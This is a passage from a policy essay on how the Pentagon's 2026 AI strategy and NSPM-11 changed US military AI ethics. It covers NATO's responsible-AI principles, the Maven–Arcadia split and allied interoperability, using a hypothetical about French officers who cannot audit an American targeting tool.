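The Pentagon has a serious argument for speed. Commercial models improve within months, and a force that takes years to approve software may face an enemy with better tools. The strategy aims to give troops new models within 30 days of public release. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. Stanley-Lockman also warned in 2021 that some ministries might treat ethics as an easy way to appear active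 in AI. There is also a democratic case for the contract rule, since voters can replace a government but not the company that writes a model's terms of service.

The argument is weaker for testing. Marijan quoted the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on tests and field unsafe systems, which could cause accidental escalation. The Department of War describes military AI as such a race. Its strategy creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also asserts, without giving evidence, that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Waiving a test of software that helps choose targets is much harder to defend than cutting months of paperwork for an office assistant, but the strategy doesn't distinguish between the two.

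### What remains of the five principles

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted it as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the directive of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

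NSPM-11 keeps more of the earlier thinking than the January strategy does. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders agencies to test them. "Controllable" means people can monitor and correct a system, which is close to the old "governable". Commanders remain accountable, although that passage is more about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties than the use of force. A ban on "ideological bias" roughly replaces "equitable", and nothing clearly corresponds to "traceable". The memorandum mentions allies only as partners with whom the State Department should share findings about threats from foreign AI.

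Neither of the two main policy documents names the five principles or formally withdraws them. The January strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. NSPM-11 cancels the Biden-era memorandum "and associated guidance", but the principles date from 2020, under the first Trump administration, so that phrase does not obviously cover them. Some older policy clearly survived, since the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the Pentagon's earlier data and AI strategy as an authority alongside the new one. Even so, the principles are best described as having lost political support, and Hegseth has publicly rejected the word "equitable".

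NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. A week after the memorandum was signed, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it expected a revision soon and that the revision might radically change the American approach. In late July, Tan was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the definitions without replacing them.

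### A broken consensus, and a shared worry about suppliers

Europeans have begun to treat the American change as a break with the alliance's common position. In a brief of 24 November 2026, the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argued that allies on both sides of the Atlantic had been moving toward shared principles under American leadership. European governments had assumed that Washington would keep to those principles, and that the weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. Instead, the centre wrote, the United States had "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. The centre urged Europeans to develop the ability to use military AI without American help.

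That account fits the January strategy well but NSPM-11 less well, because the memorandum still calls for lawful, reliable and controllable systems. It may also overstate the earlier consensus, since both 2021 surveys found agreement mainly on general principles. But a government that bought American systems assuming that shared principles would govern their development now has reason to check whether they do.

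On suppliers, the United States may have moved closer to France. NSPM-11 says that companies and adversaries must not be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations linked this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the American AI company Anthropic. NSPM-11 also criticises earlier administrations for becoming dependent on single vendors, a concern similar to the Dutch report's about lock-in.

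The clause resembles the French idea of controlled AI, though I infer this from the wording, as the memorandum does not mention France. However, France worried about foreign technology and wanted to audit algorithms and their data. The White House wants to prevent any supplier, including an American one, from interrupting a mission, and the clause does not cover access to training data. An ally could reasonably ask American companies for the same guarantee, but the companies might be unable to give it if Washington insisted on approving changes to the systems they sell to both governments.

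## Interoperability and the recommendations for working together

Stanley-Lockman compared the allies because their ethical differences might make it harder for them to fight together. Allies with different ethical views may give their forces different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If one force thinks a partner's system rests on legal or ethical assumptions it can't accept, the two forces may be unable to communicate or operate side by side.

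Ethical differences could also lead allies to quarrel over risk. An ally with strict standards might refuse to develop or send certain systems, and its partners might accuse it of leaving the danger to them. Technologically advanced allies could face the same accusation. Stanley-Lockman noted that they might send software and few troops, so that others take the casualties. Either dispute could make governments less willing to fight together, even if their equipment worked perfectly.

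### A hypothetical case: software that France cannot audit

Suppose an American-led headquarters uses a decision-support tool from an American company. The tool combines drone video, intercepted signals and patrol reports, and marks buildings that are probably enemy command posts. Officers from a French brigade serving under the headquarters ask what data the company used to train the tool. The company refuses to tell them because the data include trade secrets and classified images from a third country.

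The American staff can use the tool, since their own testers have examined the data and approved it. The French staff must first decide what kind of system it is. France's 2019 strategy requires weapons to be auditable, and this tool isn't a weapon but helps people aim them. The brigade can start using it that afternoon if French lawyers treat it as ordinary office software, but if they treat it as critical, it fails the French test for controlled AI.

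The tool then marks a farmhouse, and the headquarters orders the French artillery to strike it. The brigade commander could insist on sending a French drone to look first, which might take an hour and give the enemy time to leave. The headquarters could give the strike to an American battery instead, but if this happened every day, the Americans would do most of the firing and attract most of the return fire, and politicians in Washington would ask why.

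Testing before the operation might have helped. French engineers could have run the tool on French images whose contents they already knew and counted its mistakes, such as confusing a farmhouse with a command post. But this might not have revealed sabotage. An enemy who had tampered with the training data could have taught the tool to ignore vehicles with a particular marking, and the French test images might not have included that marking. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the tampering if they could have inspected the training data.

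The two governments in this example barely disagree about ethics, since the American principles also call for auditable data sources. Secrecy and dependence on a supplier cause the problem. A contract that gave allied inspectors access to the data might solve it, but another joint statement of principles wouldn't.

### Would misalignment "inevitably" harm joint operations?

Stanley-Lockman predicted that if governments failed to agree on AI ethics, their forces would "inevitably" find it harder to cooperate. In the survey's summary, however, she warned only that gaps "could emerge".

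The sources in the endnotes fit the cautious version better. General Denis Mercier, then head of NATO's transformation command, warned in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together". Joanna van der Merwe argued for NATO leadership on ethical AI in a 2021 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, and a 2020 RAND study of deterrence supports the point about unequal risk. The endnote attached to "inevitably" quotes Yll Bajraktari, executive director of a US commission on AI, who said that if allies joined a ban on autonomous weapons without the United States, this would "likely" make it harder for their forces to work together. These are all warnings about the future, and Stanley-Lockman cited no joint operation that had failed because allies disagreed about AI ethics.

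Allies have fought together before under different rules on weapons. Most NATO allies joined the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and the United States joined neither, yet they fought together in Afghanistan for almost two decades. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in operations with non-members that might use the weapon. Members still can't use it themselves, or expressly request its use when the choice of munition is theirs alone.

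National differences did complicate operations in Afghanistan. Governments set limits, known as caveats, on where their troops could go and what they could do, and commanders had to plan around them. Limits on AI could be harder to plan around. A commander can keep a weapon away from troops whose country bans it, but software often contributes to a shared picture of the battlefield. A French officer looking at a digital map may not know which symbols came from a tool that France hasn't approved. Stanley-Lockman's warning may therefore apply more to AI than to landmines, although "inevitably" is still too strong.

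NATO's recent experience also counts against "inevitably". Its military headquarters has adopted the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the American company Palantir. It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). That was five months after the Pentagon redefined Responsible AI. NATO's security board has also cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. The platform can run AI models from several suppliers, including France's Mistral AI, so allies can share it without all relying on the same model. However, the announcement concerns technical readiness and doesn't show how well allied troops would use the system together in combat.

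National governments are more divided over Maven. France tested its own system, Arcadia, as an alternative during NATO manoeuvres, according to Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026). In July the French and German leaders pledged to build on Arcadia to create a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military AI*.

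A November 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, described the trade-off. France hopes to have a version of Arcadia ready for the field by mid-2027, and the Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years. A person familiar with Germany's plans said that its shortlist left out Palantir, and that the listed systems wouldn't match Palantir's but should achieve about 80 percent of what was needed within a year.

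Poland chose Maven instead, in a five-year contract worth about $300 million. Its government promises to keep control of the country's data, but nobody can yet verify this, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*.

The objections in these reports are more about dependence on an American supplier and control of data than about the ethics of targeting. If Maven, Arcadia and a German platform couldn't exchange data, their users would struggle to work together even if they agreed on every ethical principle.

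NATO staff also regarded data as a major obstacle. Nguyen's May 2024 slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, listed scarce and poor-quality data first among the main challenges of military AI, followed by the opacity of AI systems and the slow development of rules. The order may not be a ranking, but NATO's plans also showed how hard it is to share data. A pilot project to open up "data silos" was to begin with public and unclassified information, the easiest kind to share. On this evidence, access to data is a more immediate problem than ethical and legal differences, though these still matter, partly because they affect which data governments are willing to share.

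### What Stanley-Lockman recommended

The survey's advice to the Pentagon can be condensed into seven recommendations:

- work first through NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense;
- help allies form their own views, and learn from theirs;
- separate the ethics of AI from the debate over autonomous weapons;
- add arms control and limits on the spread of technology to Responsible AI;
- use NATO standards to turn principles into procedures;
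- try ethical risk tools in exercises with the Five Eyes countries;
- tie ethical assessment to the adoption of AI.

NATO came first partly because several smaller allies seemed to be waiting for a common text before writing their own. NATO can't regulate its members, but it can write standards and training publications, and it already uses both to put the law of armed conflict into practice. The AI Partnership for Defense could reach countries outside the alliance. Singapore, for example, drew up preliminary principles for defence AI in March 2021, two months before it attended the forum.

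Stanley-Lockman's most practical suggestion was for the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to add tools such as Canada's ethics framework to exercises like Autonomous Warrior, where their defence researchers tested shared command software called Allied Impact in 2018. Officers could then see whether two countries' tools rated the same system differently, which is hard to learn by comparing documents. The researchers already had a working group on the law and ethics of AI.

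Two of the recommendations were hard to combine, because much of the diplomacy on military AI concerned autonomous weapons and a ministry that took up arms control would probably return to that debate. Stanley-Lockman hoped that work on the spread of technology and on confidence-building measures between rivals would give diplomats something else to discuss.

The last recommendation was a response to "ethics washing", in which an organisation publishes ethical commitments without intending to carry them out. This is harder if every AI purchase must include an ethical risk assessment. An article published by NATO (2020) had already described adopting new technology and governing it responsibly as interrelated work.

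The European Union had a smaller part in these plans because it isn't a military alliance, the United States isn't a member, and no EU body had clearly taken charge of the ethics of military AI. Its influence came mostly from its research funding and its principles for civilian AI. Finland, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands had cited those principles approvingly in a joint paper on AI in defence.

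In the companion brief, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman advised using existing defence agreements before negotiating new ones. The United States had testing agreements with 11 countries, including France, that let each side pay to use the other's facilities. An AI system that behaved predictably at an unfamiliar foreign site would give the ally some reason to trust it. Under such an agreement, the French engineers in the hypothetical case might have tested the American tool in France. Stanley-Lockman acknowledged that data sensitivity could be an obstacle, and that few existing arrangements included allies in the Indo-Pacific.

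### NATO's principles and what came of them

Within two months of the survey, on 21 October 2021, NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). It contains six principles of responsible use, which NATO described as a baseline for allies that would help to "enable interoperability".

| NATO principle, 2021 | US principle, 2020 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | NATO names humanitarian and human rights law; the US principles build on existing law |
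| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | NATO adds "clear human responsibility" |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | The US text requires "auditable" methods and data sources; NATO asks for review and validation |
| Reliability | Reliable | NATO tests "robustness" instead of "effectiveness", and mentions certification |
| Governability | Governable | NATO adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
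| Bias mitigation | Equitable | NATO also covers bias in data sets |

The NATO and Pentagon principles share several phrases, including "judgment and care" and "explicit, well-defined". NATO also uses "robustness", the word that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed and the Pentagon had replaced. The difference on audits could matter in practice, because a French officer who wanted to inspect an American tool would find firmer support in the Pentagon's principle than in NATO's.

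NATO was already preparing the strategy when the survey appeared, so its adoption doesn't show that the survey had any influence. In October 2021, Stanley-Lockman and Edward Hunter Christie, who had also written the 2020 article, explained the strategy in *NATO Review*, the alliance's magazine. Because of this connection, NATO's later statements aren't entirely independent support for the survey's argument, though it's unclear from the byline whether Stanley-Lockman helped write the strategy itself.

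In October 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board, with one expert nominated by each member country. According to NATO, the board would write practical toolkits and a certification standard, and the people running NATO's own AI projects would periodically assess those projects against the six principles. NATO can impose this process on its own headquarters and agencies, but most of the forces it would command in a war belong to national governments, which may use the tools but don't have to.

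Engineers needed such tools. Michael Street of NATO's communications agency said in *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*, a 2022 Brookings Institution panel discussion, that his team was looking for ways to prove that its projects complied with the principles. The team could already test accuracy and performance, and wanted a similarly methodical check for responsible use.

The certification standard was meant to provide one. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether the board did. The revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed "a growing range of standards" and assessment templates among the results the alliance hoped to achieve.

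That revision kept the six principles. NATO also called for alliance-wide testing of AI and for "growing interoperability between all AI systems". Allies would commit to integrating AI through NATO's defence planning process, with measurable steps. This came close to Stanley-Lockman's idea of tying ethics to adoption, although the published summary doesn't make an ethical assessment a condition of those commitments.

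The principles remained in use after US policy changed. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) still includes them as an appendix. The fund invests in technology companies on behalf of a group of allies that doesn't include the United States, so its policy is better evidence of European commitment than of American commitment.

### The Partnership and the wider diplomacy

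The AI Partnership for Defense had grown to 16 countries by May 2021. At the Brookings panel in January 2022, Michael Gibson of the British defence ministry said it had "16 or 17" and called the forum critical to a common understanding. He also expected the forthcoming British principles to align closely with those of the United States and NATO, and said British officials had been learning from their partners. His remarks are some evidence that allies were influencing each other's views, as Stanley-Lockman had hoped, though they don't show which forum was responsible.

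The Partnership's current status is unclear. In 2022, the Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had convened the Partnership, into a new office. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gives the Partnership no role.

The United States also tried to build support beyond its allies. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, it launched a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration took up Stanley-Lockman's advice to promote international norms, but it dealt with AI and autonomy together instead of separating them.

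The Dutch foreign ministry launched an expert commission, GC REAIM, at the same summit, and the commission published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". Support was much weaker at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only about a third of the countries attending signed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.
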